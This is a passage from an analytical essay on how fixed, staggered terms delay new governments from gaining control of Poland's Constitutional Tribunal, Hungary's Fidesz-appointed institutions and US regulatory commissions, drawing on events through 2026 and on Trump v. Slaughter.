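If seats had opened only when terms expired, the coalition would have gained its eighth in January 2027, 3.1 years after it took office. That date moved forward to September 2026 because one judge, Krystyna Pawłowicz, a former PiS politician whose term ran until December 2028, retired early on health grounds. Her departure and the end of Michał Warciński's term left nine judges in office, according to Brussels Signal's *Tusk government prepares to defy Polish president and move in judges* (2026).

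The wait was shorter than 4.2 years because the eight terms in the last column all began between December 2015 and January 2018, so they ended within 26 months of each other. If the terms had been evenly spaced, the eighth seat would not have opened until February 2028, after the parliamentary election due in autumn 2027. By filling the court so quickly, PiS had shortened the time its majority there would last after it left government.

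The judges' terms would have ended even closer together if three PiS appointees had not died in office. Lech Morawski and Henryk Cioch, who held two of the three disputed seats from 2015, died in 2017. Grzegorz Jędrejek, who joined in February 2017, died in 2021. PiS replaced each with a judge who received a new nine-year term. If all three had completed their terms, five seats would have opened in December 2024 and the coalition would have reached eight seats in February 2026. The replacements delayed that by eleven months, which benefited PiS only after it had lost power.

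### Why the coalition left seats empty

The Sejm elected nobody to the Tribunal until March 2026, although three seats had been open since December 2024. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, describes the government's policy as total non-cooperation. The government argued that the three unlawfully filled seats, together with flaws in the appointment of the Tribunal's last two heads, had compromised the whole body. It cited judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice, and refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings. PiS had also withheld judgments in 2016, when it faced a hostile court.

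The coalition hoped to replace this court by legislation. Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026), an essay by Maria Skóra, describes a package of bills that would have made appointments less partisan, kept politicians off the court for a period after they left politics and given it a fresh start. The ministry also drafted a constitutional amendment. But the coalition had only 248 seats in the Sejm, and with every deputy voting it needed 276 to override a veto and more to amend the constitution. It therefore depended on a friendly president succeeding Andrzej Duda, but the PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the 2025 election.

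In 300Polityka's *Bogucki* (2026), Zbigniew Bogucki, the head of Nawrocki's office, accuses the coalition of deliberately leaving the seats empty to paralyse the court. The vacancies did disable the full bench, which needs eleven judges. Only nine remained from December 2025 because the coalition had not elected anyone to the empty seats.

The Sejm's delay in filling seats gave Nawrocki a reason to refuse oaths. Four of the six seats had opened while Duda was president, and if the Sejm had filled them promptly, Duda would have had to decide whether to hear those judges' oaths. The delay did not postpone the coalition's majority, which required eight seats, because too few had opened.

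### The oath as a second veto

On 13 March 2026 the Sejm elected six constitutional court judges. On 1 April President Nawrocki swore in two of them, Magdalena Bentkowska and Dariusz Szostek, but not the other four. Notes from Poland's *President swears in Poland's first new constitutional court judges for four years* (2026) reports Bogucki's explanation that two seats had fallen vacant during Nawrocki's term, which began in August 2025, and that two more judges were enough for a full bench of eleven.

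The first reason resembles the Tribunal's December 2015 ruling that each Sejm elects judges to the seats that fall vacant during its own term. But that rule determines which Sejm elects a judge, and all six seats had opened during the current Sejm's term. Jakub Jaraczewski, a rule-of-law researcher, replied that Polish law does not limit the president to swearing in judges whose seats opened during his own term. Szostek, in XYZ's *A partial oath, a full-blown dispute*, pointed out that the Sejm had elected all six judges under the same resolution, so a president who accepted it for two had to accept it for the other four.

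The second reason may explain more. The nine remaining judges all came from the PiS years, so swearing in two more restored the full bench and left the PiS-era judges with a majority of nine to two. Swearing in six would have made it nine to six, leaving the coalition two seats short of a majority.

The four remaining judges wrote to Nawrocki on 26 March and again on 1 April to ask for a date to take the oath, according to XYZ's *Dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal. Testing the boundaries*. On 9 April they were sworn in at parliament without him. Polskie Radio, the public broadcaster, reported that four former heads of the Tribunal attended. The judges used a notary and sent the documents to the president's office, but the Tribunal's head, Bogdan Święczkowski, refused to let them take up their posts.

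Both sides relied on the word *wobec* in the statute. A judge takes the oath *wobec* the president, which can mean in front of him or addressed to him. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, argued that it need not mean face to face, but Bogucki insisted that it did. Duda, who had refused to swear in validly elected judges in 2015, now said that a president was bound by parliament's choice, but that judges still had to take the oath in the president's presence.

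In early February, before the Sejm had elected anyone, PiS deputies challenged the president's duty to hear the oath at the Tribunal. I-CONnect's *The decision of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* analyses the case as K 3/26. The Tribunal sided with the president on 12 May, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026). The ruling, by a court composed of PiS appointees, released a PiS-backed president from the duty that an earlier bench had imposed on his predecessor in 2015.

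The next two appointments undermined Nawrocki's argument about dates. Andrzej Zielonacki's term ended on 28 June, and Nawrocki swore in his successor, Sławomir Patyra, a constitutional lawyer from Lublin. In September the Sejm elected Maciej Berek, a former minister close to Tusk. Nawrocki refused to swear him in, although that seat had also opened during Nawrocki's presidency. His side now objected that Berek had doubtful qualifications and had been an active politician until recently. The second complaint has some merit, although PiS had moved two of its own politicians from the Sejm to the Tribunal in 2019.

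By then Nawrocki had accepted three of eight judges and refused five, and the oath was working as a second veto over appointments. Requiring two sides to agree can restrain partisan appointments, as in Waller's model, but Poland's constitution gives the choice of judges to the Sejm alone. A president who can refuse an oath for any reason can keep a seat empty until he leaves office. Nawrocki's term runs until August 2030, so if he had refused everyone, the coalition would have waited more than six and a half years for its first judge, regardless of how many terms ended in the meantime.

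The refusals also hurt PiS's side. When Justyn Piskorski left in September, only ten of the judges Nawrocki recognised remained, one too few for a full bench.

In October the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the powers of the President* (2026), number 1294/2026, requested by a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, rejected this use of the oath. According to the recommendations quoted in 24Kurier's *Komisja Wenecka* (2026), the president should hear oaths promptly and claim no control over how the Sejm elects judges. If he refuses or delays, the law should allow judges to take the oath without him, provided that they use the prescribed words, the act is properly verified and the president receives the oath.

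The opinion is not binding, but the coalition used it. According to Nasz Dziennik's *Opinia Komisji Weneckiej* (2026), the speaker of the Sejm cited it on 13 October, the day the Commission published it, and announced that judges whom Nawrocki had refused to swear in would take the oath in another form. Berek then took his oath without the president.

### The takeover of 30 October

The coalition had now elected eight judges, but Święczkowski still controlled the building and the assignment of cases. On 30 October all eight entered the Tribunal under state protection, while riot police held back protesters. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month. She declared the leadership incapable of acting properly and invoked a rule that makes the judge with the longest judicial experience the acting head (Jaraczewski 2026, *The Oath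 "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*). Nawrocki cut short a trip to Senegal and went to the Tribunal, where he and Korwin-Piotrowska clashed.

On 3 November she convened the general assembly of the court's judges. The eight attended, while the seven appointed under PiS stayed away. According to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026), the assembly needs two thirds of the court's fifteen judges, or ten, so it was two short.

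The eight reached a quorum by reducing the number of judges who counted. They left out the two suspended leaders and Jarosław Wyrembak, the last holder of one of the three disputed seats. That left twelve judges, so the required two thirds was eight. If they had counted even one of the excluded judges, the assembly would have needed nine.

The calculation is also partly circular. Korwin-Piotrowska was one of the five judges whom Nawrocki had refused. She could suspend the leaders only if her oath was valid, and the quorum depended on those suspensions. If the five oaths were invalid, only three judges with an undisputed right to vote attended the meeting. PiS had likewise redefined the assembly to suit itself in December 2016.

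On 18 November the Supreme Court issued a resolution on the dispute. Its main findings, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026), were that a Tribunal ruling is valid only if every judge on the bench took the oath in the president's presence, and that a ruling takes effect even if the government does not publish it. By then the government had withheld 85 rulings from publication. Żurek dismissed the resolution, saying the judges who issued it had themselves been unlawfully appointed.

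In late November the eight judges suspended Święczkowski for a further twelve months, as Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026) reports, and he called them "robed usurpers". On 4 December they voted to assign waiting cases to judges in alphabetical order, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026). Sowa (2026), in *Spadek po Przyłębskiej i Święczkowskim. 1172 sprawy zaległy w szufladach TK*, counts 1,172 waiting cases that nobody had touched.

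If the five disputed oaths count, the coalition gained control of the Tribunal on 30 October 2026, an actual delay of 2.9 years, compared with thirteen months for PiS. If they do not count, the coalition still has only three judges on the Tribunal.

### Do long terms protect a captured court?

Fixed terms protect whoever holds the seat, including a judge who obtained it unlawfully. A party can therefore break the rules to take control of a court and then demand that its successor obey them. Sadurski (2026) makes this objection bluntly in *What the Oath-Taking Opinion Really Means*, arguing that strict obedience to rules the old government made to keep power after losing an election can make the damage permanent. He calls the result a "Sisyphean democracy" and sees post-2023 Poland as the clearest case. He welcomes the Venice Commission's opinion because it resists that kind of obedience.

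One common reply is that any repair should follow the same rules as everything else, because a government that ignores fixed terms when it thinks the cause is good sets a precedent for the next government. Angelika Nussberger, Sadurski's colleague on the Venice Commission, takes roughly this position. She says that measures to restore the rule of law must, as a rule, respect it themselves, but she allows exceptions where following existing legislation would prolong an unacceptable situation.

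The other reply, that an unlawfully filled seat deserves no protection, is persuasive but covers only three seats. PiS had filled the other twelve when they were lawfully open to it. If the coalition had been able to treat the three disputed seats as vacant and fill them immediately in December 2023, expiries alone would have given it its eighth seat in June 2026, when Zielonacki left, instead of January 2027. The illegality of 2015 therefore justifies shortening the delay by seven months, but not ending the terms of the other twelve judges.

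The government's theory of contamination goes further, because under it every ruling is tainted. The theory is a reason to distrust benches that include disputed judges, but it gives the Sejm no additional seats to fill. Nawrocki's side can also use the same argument against any bench that includes one of the five judges he refused, and the Supreme Court has effectively agreed. Szczerbiak warns of a lasting "legal dualism", in which a court's authority depends on which camp one supports.

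PiS and Nawrocki called the October action a coup. People outside their camp also raised doubts. Marcin Wiącek, the human rights commissioner and a constitutional lawyer, had said in April that the law requires the president to swear judges in. Notes from Poland reported this as support for Nawrocki's objection to the ceremony in parliament. Skóra, who has no doubt that PiS captured the Tribunal, contrasts the scenes there with the return to normality that Tusk had promised.

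The suspension is harder to defend than the oaths. The Venice Commission supported a way to complete an oath without the president, but its recommendations cover oaths and other judicial appointments, not the removal of a court's leadership. In Rzeczpospolita's *Sędzia Korwin-Piotrowska chodzi na pilates* (2026), Korwin-Piotrowska answers that the Tribunal was not working. Święczkowski had indeed kept out judges whom the Sejm had elected. But if obstruction counts as incapacity, a new majority on any court can remove its head the same way. The coalition also has uses for a cooperative court. Wprost's *50 spraw dla „odzyskanego" TK. Rząd ma listę spraw „do załatwienia* (2026) relays a report that the coalition has drawn up a list of about fifty cases for the new bench.

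Waiting would not have solved the coalition's problem, however. Wyrembak's term ends in January 2027, three months after the takeover, which would give the Sejm a ninth seat to fill but would not make Nawrocki hear any more judges' oaths. Hungary's new government also inherited a court filled by its predecessor, but it has an option that Poland's lacks. Its majority is large enough to change the constitution, as IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* points out.

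### Eight terms that end in 2035

The coalition has meanwhile created a tighter cluster of term end dates than the one it inherited. The terms of the six judges elected in March 2026 end in March 2035, Patyra's ends that June, and Berek's ends that September. If all these appointments stand, eight of the fifteen seats will open within about six months. If the Sejm had filled each seat as it fell vacant, the same eight terms would have ended over 21 months.

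On the normal four-year cycle, the next parliamentary election would follow shortly afterwards, in autumn 2035. The Sejm elected in 2031 could therefore choose a majority of the court just before its term ends, and this time it would have the legal right to fill all of those seats.

One proposal would lengthen the delay. Wprost's *Tak ma zmienić się Trybunał Konstytucyjny. 12 sędziów i 12-letnie kadencje* (2026) describes a plan from Rozwój Plus, the group around the former PiS prime minister Mateusz Morawiecki, for a Constitutional Tribunal of twelve judges with twelve-year terms. If the first twelve judges' terms were staggered to end a year apart, one seat would open each year, and a new government would need at least six years to fill the seven seats that make a majority.

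## Hungary 2010 to 2026: long terms set by a dominant party

Twice between 2010 and 2026, a new Hungarian government with two thirds of the seats in parliament inherited officeholders chosen by its opponents. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won such a majority in 2010, and the central bank governor it inherited served out the almost three years left in his term. Fidesz then gave its own appointees terms of nine and twelve years. In April 2026 it lost to a party that also won two thirds of the seats, and several of Fidesz's most important appointees were out of office within four months.

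### The governor stayed, but the council changed

András Simor began a six-year term as governor of the Hungarian National Bank in March 2007. Orbán's government, which took office on 29 May 2010, wanted lower interest rates and pressed him to resign. Parliament cut his salary by about three quarters, but he stayed until his term ended on 3 March 2013.

Hungarian law alone could not have protected the central bank governor, because Fidesz had enough votes to amend the constitution. But EU law allows a member state to dismiss its governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and the governor can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

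That protected Simor's post but not his control of interest rates, which the bank's Monetary Council sets by majority vote. The council then had seven members with six-year terms: Simor, his two deputies and four external members. All four external seats fell vacant in March 2011. Parliament had already changed the law to remove the governor's role in nominating external members and give the task to one of its own committees. It filled the four seats that month.

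Fidesz waited less than ten months for four of the seven seats because the terms were bunched together. With evenly spaced terms, a new government would have waited at least 2.6 years.

The new members did not immediately use their majority against Simor. The council raised its main rate from 6% to 7% in late 2011, when the forint was weak. On 28 August 2012 the four external members outvoted Simor and his deputies by 4 to 3 and cut the rate to 6.75%. The council cut the rate again every month, and it was 5.25% when Simor left. György Matolcsy, Orbán's economy minister, succeeded him.

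The governor's term therefore delayed his replacement by 33 months. But the government had appointed a majority of the council after 10 months, and that majority overruled him after 27 months.

### Nine years, twelve years

Fidesz used other methods against the courts, including enlarging the Constitutional Court and forcing older judges into early retirement. Long terms were meant to preserve the results. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, calls long terms one of the pillars of the Orbán system and says that their formal purpose was stability but they also entrenched officials Fidesz had chosen.

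The table shows the main offices as they stood before the 2026 election. Parliament has 199 seats, so a two-thirds vote of all deputies requires 133 votes.

| Office | Term in years | Term due to end | Votes needed for a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court judge | 12 | 2037 for the court's president, Péter Polt | 133 |
| President of the State Audit Office | 12 | 2034 | 133 |
| Prosecutor general | 9 | June 2034 | 133 |
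| President of the Kúria, the supreme court | 9 | January 2030 | 133 |
| Media Council member | 9 | late 2028 | 133 |
| Central bank governor | 6 | March 2031 | None; the president appoints on the prime minister's proposal |
| President of the Republic | 5 | March 2029 | 133, or a simple majority in a second round |

The audit head and the central bank governor also sit on the three-member Budget Council, with a chair whom the president of the republic appoints for six years. The council could veto the state budget, and the president may dissolve parliament if it has not adopted a budget by the end of March. Fidesz appointees could therefore have blocked a new government's budget and then forced an election.

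Fidesz also restarted some of the terms shortly before it lost power. Polt had been prosecutor general for most of the Orbán years, and his third term ran until 2028. *Távozik hivatalából a legfőbb ügyész, augusztus 25-i hatállyal szűnik meg a megbízatása* (Simon, 2026) reports that he resigned in May 2025 and that parliament elected Gábor Bálint Nagy to a new nine-year term in June. Polt became a constitutional judge for a twelve-year term. His resignation, eleven months before the election, extended Fidesz's choice of prosecutor general by six years and gave the party a court president until 2037.

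### How a term can continue indefinitely

A two-thirds rule is meant to make parties agree on a candidate. It did so in 2016, when Fidesz had lost its two-thirds majority through by-election defeats and needed votes from LMP, a small green party, to elect four constitutional judges. Both sides had a reason to bargain, since the seats would otherwise have stayed empty.

A holdover rule, which keeps members in office until a successor arrives, removes a reason for the party that chose the incumbent to agree on a replacement. Suppose a party with two thirds of parliament appoints a prosecutor general for nine years and later loses an election but keeps 67 of the 199 seats. When the nine years end, the new majority proposes a successor, but the old party's deputies can deny every candidate the 133 votes needed. The old prosecutor then stays until an election leaves that party with fewer than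 67 seats or the party agrees to a successor.

The calculation for Poland assumed that a government could fill a seat whenever a term expired. Where a successor needs a two-thirds vote and the incumbent stays until one is elected, a government with fewer than 133 votes cannot fill the seat on its own, so the length of the term does not limit how long it may have to wait. Both rules applied to Hungary's prosecutor general. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, recommended in 2015 that Hungary review the arrangement because a minority in parliament could use it to keep an incumbent in office.

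Dropping either the holdover rule or the two-thirds rule would restore an end date. But without holdover, the seat may stay empty after the incumbent leaves, and without the two-thirds rule, each new majority picks its own candidate. A compromise is to keep both rules but add a way out of deadlock, such as a lower threshold after several failed votes. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, want the opposition to have a real say in electing constitutional judges, with safeguards against stalling.

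### Tisza's first four months

In the election of 12 April 2026, Fidesz won 52 seats, fewer than the 67 needed to block a two-thirds majority. Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won 141, eight more than it needed for that majority. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May.

The margin owed a lot to the electoral system. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, almost exactly the same bonus Fidesz received in 2022. With nine fewer deputies, Tisza could have governed comfortably, but it could not have amended the constitution or replaced any official whose successor needed 133 votes.

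During the campaign, Magyar had promised to remove the heads of the captured institutions if they did not resign. The main means of removing them was the Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law, Hungary's constitution. Parliament adopted it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6 in a session that Fidesz boycotted, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).

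President Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, was the first to lose office. A one-off clause in the amendment ended his term the day after the amendment took effect. Sulyok had refused to resign, and the government had announced that it would start proceedings to remove him if he did not sign. He said he had no choice, and Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) dates his signature to 18 July, the last of the five days he had to sign.

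The amendment removed five Constitutional Court judges under two provisions. One restored an age limit of 70, which Fidesz had abolished, and applied it to sitting judges. Polt and three colleagues, Mária Haszonicsné Ádám, Miklós Juhász and Zoltán Lomnici, left under it on 1 September, as Kovács (2026) reports in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*. The other provision bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again and ends the term of any constitutional judge it covers. It had already removed Csaba Hende, a deputy from 2002 to 2025.

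Nagy, the prosecutor general, resigned on 22 July and left office on 25 August. Simon describes him as the first of the senior officeholders to go voluntarily, though only after months of public demands that they all leave.

| Officeholder | Term due to end | Left office | Time after 9 May | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Sulyok | March 2029 | July 2026 | 10 weeks | One-off constitutional clause |
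| Prosecutor general Nagy | June 2034 | 25 August 2026 | 15 weeks | Resignation |
| Constitutional Court president Polt | 2037 | 1 September 2026 | 16 weeks | Age limit of 70 |
| Constitutional judge Hende | 2037 | by 1 September 2026 | under 16 weeks | Bar on long-serving deputies |

Sulyok's term should have delayed his replacement by 2.8 years, Nagy's by 8 and Polt's by 11. The longest terms delayed replacement hardly more than the shortest, because the same 133 votes could end all of them.

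Tisza handled the Budget Council differently. Gizińska reports that the amendment abolished the council's veto over the budget. Its members could then serve out their terms without obstructing the government. The amendment also shortened some future terms, from twelve years to nine for constitutional judges and from nine to six for the presidents of the Kúria and of the National Office for the Judiciary, which administers the courts.

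The two court heads stayed in office longer. The amendment allows judges to start a recall instead of removing the two directly, but Fazekas and colleagues noted in August that the government had not yet tabled the detailed rules. According to the government's public statements, two thirds of participating judges would have to support a recall before parliament could vote on it. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) warns that judges may stay silent for fear of retaliation if the attempt fails. A court head could also lose the support of most judges and stay in office. The committee, a human rights organisation where Fazekas and her colleagues work, would have preferred an amendment that ended both terms once successors were elected under the new rules.

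These removals alone have not given Tisza a majority on the Constitutional Court either. Sereg (2026), in *Sulyok Tamás elmozdítása még csak az első lépés, a java most jön*, expected six of the fifteen seats to need filling during 2026, two short of a majority. The judges elected with LMP's votes in 2016 have twelve-year terms that run until late 2028, so their seats would probably complete the majority about two and a half years after Magyar took office. Evenly spaced twelve-year terms would have guaranteed a delay of 5.6 years. If parliament fills the six seats together, their new nine-year terms will also end at about the same time, in 2035.

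### May a constitutional majority cut terms short?

Nobody disputes that Tisza had the votes. But people who agree that Fidesz had captured these institutions are divided over whether a government that promises to restore the rule of law may use those votes this way.

The Helsinki Committee makes the best case for removal. It argues that officeholders are protected from dismissal so that they can check the government without fear, and that the protection loses its purpose if they persistently fail to do so and have helped to wear down the rule of law. The committee relies on a Venice Commission opinion on Poland from March 2026. Under its reading, protection from removal is a secondary guarantee that may give way when the rule of law has to be restored. The existing procedure for removing a president, impeachment, was unlikely to succeed because the case goes to the Constitutional Court,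 whose judges Fidesz had chosen.

This argument holds only if the government gives clear public reasons, consults widely, avoids disproportionate harm and lets an independent procedure choose the successors. Tisza did poorly on the first two. It allowed five days for comments, where Hungarian law requires at least eight for ordinary bills, and it gave little reason for removing the president beyond a loss of public trust. The committee accepted the removals as necessary but called the draft "procedurally vulnerable".

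The committee also thought the criterion was wrong. Fidesz had abolished the system under which government and opposition nominated constitutional judges together, and then filled the court alone. The committee wanted to end the terms of every judge elected that way and keep those whom both sides had supported. This would have removed more people than the age limit did, but because of how they got their seats, which is unrelated to Polt's age or Hende's years in parliament.

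Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) agrees that the government has a mandate to reverse the stacking of institutions, but objects to removal without due process. It compares the new age limit of 70 with Fidesz's 2011 reform, which lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges to 62 and pushed out senior ones. The EU's Court of Justice found that reform unlawful in 2012. The parallel isn't exact, since 70 is a common limit in Europe and had applied in Hungary before. But Tisza applied it to sitting judges within weeks, without the transitional period that the Venice Commission recommends for new limits on judges' terms.

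A closer precedent is the case of András Baka, the Supreme Court president whose term ended three and a half years early when Fidesz's constitution took effect in 2012. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that Hungary had violated his rights, partly because no court could review his removal. Baka has now succeeded Sulyok as president of the republic. Baka's case concerned a judge, so it supports a complaint by Polt better than one by Sulyok, whose office is political.

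As in Poland, critics also object to the precedent. Gizińska notes that any future government with two thirds of the seats could use the same method. In Hungary one party or another has won that many at every election since 2010, most recently with little more than half the vote, so the risk is greater than in countries where such majorities are rare and it might be acceptable. If a constitutional majority may end terms whenever it judges an institution captured, fixed terms in Hungary restrain only governments with less than two thirds of the seats.

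This objection is serious, but it is weakened by the fact that restraint by Tisza could not bind its successors. Fidesz ended Baka's term without any such precedent, and a future government with the same intentions would have the same votes. Tisza could have made its action harder to imitate by setting out what each officeholder had done and giving the opposition a share in choosing the replacements, both of which the Helsinki Committee asked for.

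Fidesz and its ally KDNP challenged the amendment at the Constitutional Court in July. Sulyok had already asked the Venice Commission whether a parliament may remove an indirectly elected president without finding that he broke the law. The Commission first planned an urgent opinion, then postponed it to October, and later added questions from the government about drafting a new constitution. The Commission is due to adopt the opinion at its session on 11–12 December 2026, almost five months after Sulyok signed away his office (Sereg 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*).

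## United States regulatory commissions: measured delays and the 2026 end of removal protection

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump began dismissing members of federal regulatory commissions whom Congress had protected from dismissal. He needed no votes to do this, whereas Tisza needed two thirds of Hungary's parliament to end officials' terms early. On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he had been free to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and members of most similar bodies have probably lost their protection too. Before Trump's dismissals, new presidents had usually waited for seats to open, and researchers had measured how long that took.

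### Five members, no more than three from one party

Congress first used the design in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress repeated those words in 1914 when it created the FTC, which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. The FTC's five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The Partnership for Public Service found party caps of some kind at 23 of the 33 full-time federal boards and commissions.

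A party cap can shorten the delay, and it can make the order in which terms end matter more than their length. Without a cap, a party that held the White House for long enough could fill all five seats on the FTC, and the next president would need three vacancies to gain a majority, which takes at least 2.8 years. With a cap of three, the next president usually starts with two allies and needs only one more seat, which must come from the other party. If such a seat is the next to open, the wait is at most 1.4 years. If the two allies' terms end first, the president must use the first two vacancies to replace them, and the wait is between 2.8 and 4.2 years.

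Presidents also gain some influence on their first day, because at many commissions they choose which member is chair. *Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) describes how reorganisations under Presidents Truman and Kennedy turned chairs into something like chief executives, who hire the staff and decide which proposals come to a vote. A chair whose party is in the minority can't pass anything, but can keep the majority's proposals off the agenda.

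### How long presidents waited, from Harding to George W. Bush

Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, collected data on twelve commissions under every president from Warren Harding, who took office in 1921, to George W. Bush. Each of their ninety observations covers one commission during one president's first term. Their averages exclude presidents who were in office when a commission began, since they had filled every seat at once, and the Federal Election Commission, where neither party may hold more than half the seats.

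They used two measures of control, because commissioners might vote with their party or with the president who appointed them. Under the first, a president gains control once a majority of members belong to the president's party, including any appointed by earlier presidents. Under the second, the president must have personally appointed a majority.

| What the president gained | Average wait |
|---|---|
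| A majority from the president's own party | 9 to 10 months |
| The same, after a president of the other party | 13 to 14 months |
| The same, after a president of the same party | 1 to 2 months |
| A majority whom the president had appointed | 26 months |

Presidents got a majority from their own party in every case except Jimmy Carter's at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Presidents appointed a majority of members in about 90% of cases, and most of the exceptions were presidencies shorter than a full term, such as Harding's and Kennedy's.

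The 26-month wait is fairly short. With five evenly spaced seats, five-year terms, the most common length among these commissions, should delay an appointed majority by 24 to 36 months, and seven-year terms by 34 to 50. The most likely reason for the short wait is that members often left early. From 1930 to 1980, the average commissioner left between nine and seventeen months before the term ended.

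After the White House changed hands, commissioners from the new president's party left on average 11 months before their terms ended, while those from the opposition left 4.5 months before. Devins and Lewis suggest that opposition members stayed longer because they knew that leaving would give the president influence sooner. Many used holdover rules to stay after their terms had expired.

Outgoing presidents lengthened the delay further by giving members of their own party the seats with the most time left. As a result, the first terms to end under a new president tended to belong to members of the new president's party, which is the slow case in the arithmetic above. Presidents who took over from the other party found 0.76 vacancies per commission, against 0.39 for those who succeeded a president of their own party. But the additional vacancies were in seats that their own party had held,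 so filling them only restored the party's previous share. This tactic resembles a midnight appointment, but a president can use it years before leaving office, by choosing who gets which seat.

The delay also grew over time. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of twenty months to gain party majorities. One cause was that the Senate had taken longer to confirm commissioners since the mid-1970s. As the parties polarized, opposition senators delayed nominees until the president accepted committed partisans for the opposition's seats. By the end of 2007, a dispute over one nominee had left the Federal Election Commission with no Senate-confirmed members whose terms were still running.

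Polarisation also made commissioners more likely to vote with their party, so a president with a party majority had more influence over a commission than earlier presidents had. A party majority is therefore the better measure of capture for recent presidents, who waited longer for one but had firmer control once they got it.

### What early departures do to the schedule

While party majorities were taking longer to arrive, commissioners other than chairs were serving for less time. Feinstein and Zaring's data cover 684 commissioners from each body's creation to early 2022. Non-chairs who joined in the 1980s served an average of 6.0 years, compared with 5.1 for those who joined in the 1990s, 4.8 in the 2000s and 3.9 in the 2010s. Chairs served about five and a half years throughout. The study excludes people who were still in office when it ended, including some who joined in the 2010s and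 would have raised that decade's average. The last drop is therefore probably smaller than it looks, but the exclusion casts little doubt on the earlier ones.

When members leave sooner, seats on a staggered commission open more often, even though the statute has not changed. On a five-seat commission, a seat opens about every fourteen months if members stay for six years on average, and about every nine months if they stay for 3.9 years. With evenly spaced departures, the third seat would open 2.4 to 3.6 years into a presidency if stays average six years, but after only 1.6 to 2.3 years if they average 3.9. Lengthening the statutory term would add little to that delay, because members leave well before it ends.

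Early departures also leave a commission with less experience. With five members on staggered five-year terms, one member should always be in their fifth year and know how the agency works. When most members leave early, the commission may have no one that experienced.

These findings can be reconciled with the longer waits under Clinton and Bush if the members who leave early are mainly the president's allies. A president then makes more appointments without gaining any seats from the other party. Feinstein and Zaring accept that opposition members stay longer, and say this complicates their argument without overturning it. Early departures should therefore shorten the wait for an appointed majority more than the wait for a party majority.

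### Two dismissals at the FTC

When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned her seat a few weeks later, as is customary, which left two members from each party. Trump had nominated a Republican to replace her, so his party needed only the Senate's confirmation to gain a majority.

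In March, without waiting for it, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and wrote that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter, whom Trump had first nominated in 2018 and the Senate had confirmed for a second term in 2024, sued to get her job back.

A 1935 ruling, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, seemed to settle the case in her favour. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, over policy disagreements two years into a seven-year term. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could forbid such dismissals. It reasoned that the FTC did not exercise the president's executive power, because its work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created many more commissions with the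 same protection.

Roosevelt lost the case, but Humphrey never returned to his seat. He died before the ruling, and his estate could claim only unpaid salary. The 1935 precedent still stood when Slaughter was dismissed. A district court ordered her reinstatement and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it in 2025 and kept her out while it considered the case. Removal protection delays a president only if courts can reinstate a dismissed member quickly, and in both cases the president had what he wanted long before the final judgment.

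### The majority's case and the dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* began from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. Roberts reasoned that no president can carry out every law alone, so officials have to act on the president's behalf, and those the president cannot dismiss can use presidential power against the president's wishes. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Roberts counted all of this as executive power and concluded that the president must be able to remove FTC commissioners at will. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

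The democratic part of Roberts's argument was that when one elected person is responsible for all executive decisions, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also doubted that protected commissioners are free of politics, because he thought an agency that does not answer to the president tends to answer to Congress instead.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the constitution contains no provision on removal except for impeachment, and that Congress and presidents had accepted protected commissions for about 140 years. She argued that accountability is one value among several and that Congress may sometimes prefer stability or impartiality. Presidents could already name the FTC's chair, influence its budget and dismiss members who neglected their duties, and the commission's priorities shifted from one administration to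 the next.

The measured delays support Sotomayor on this last point. After a change of party, the average president had a party majority within 14 months, which left almost three years of the term, so the loss of accountability was modest. The delay had grown by the time of Clinton and Bush, but even twenty months is less than half a term.

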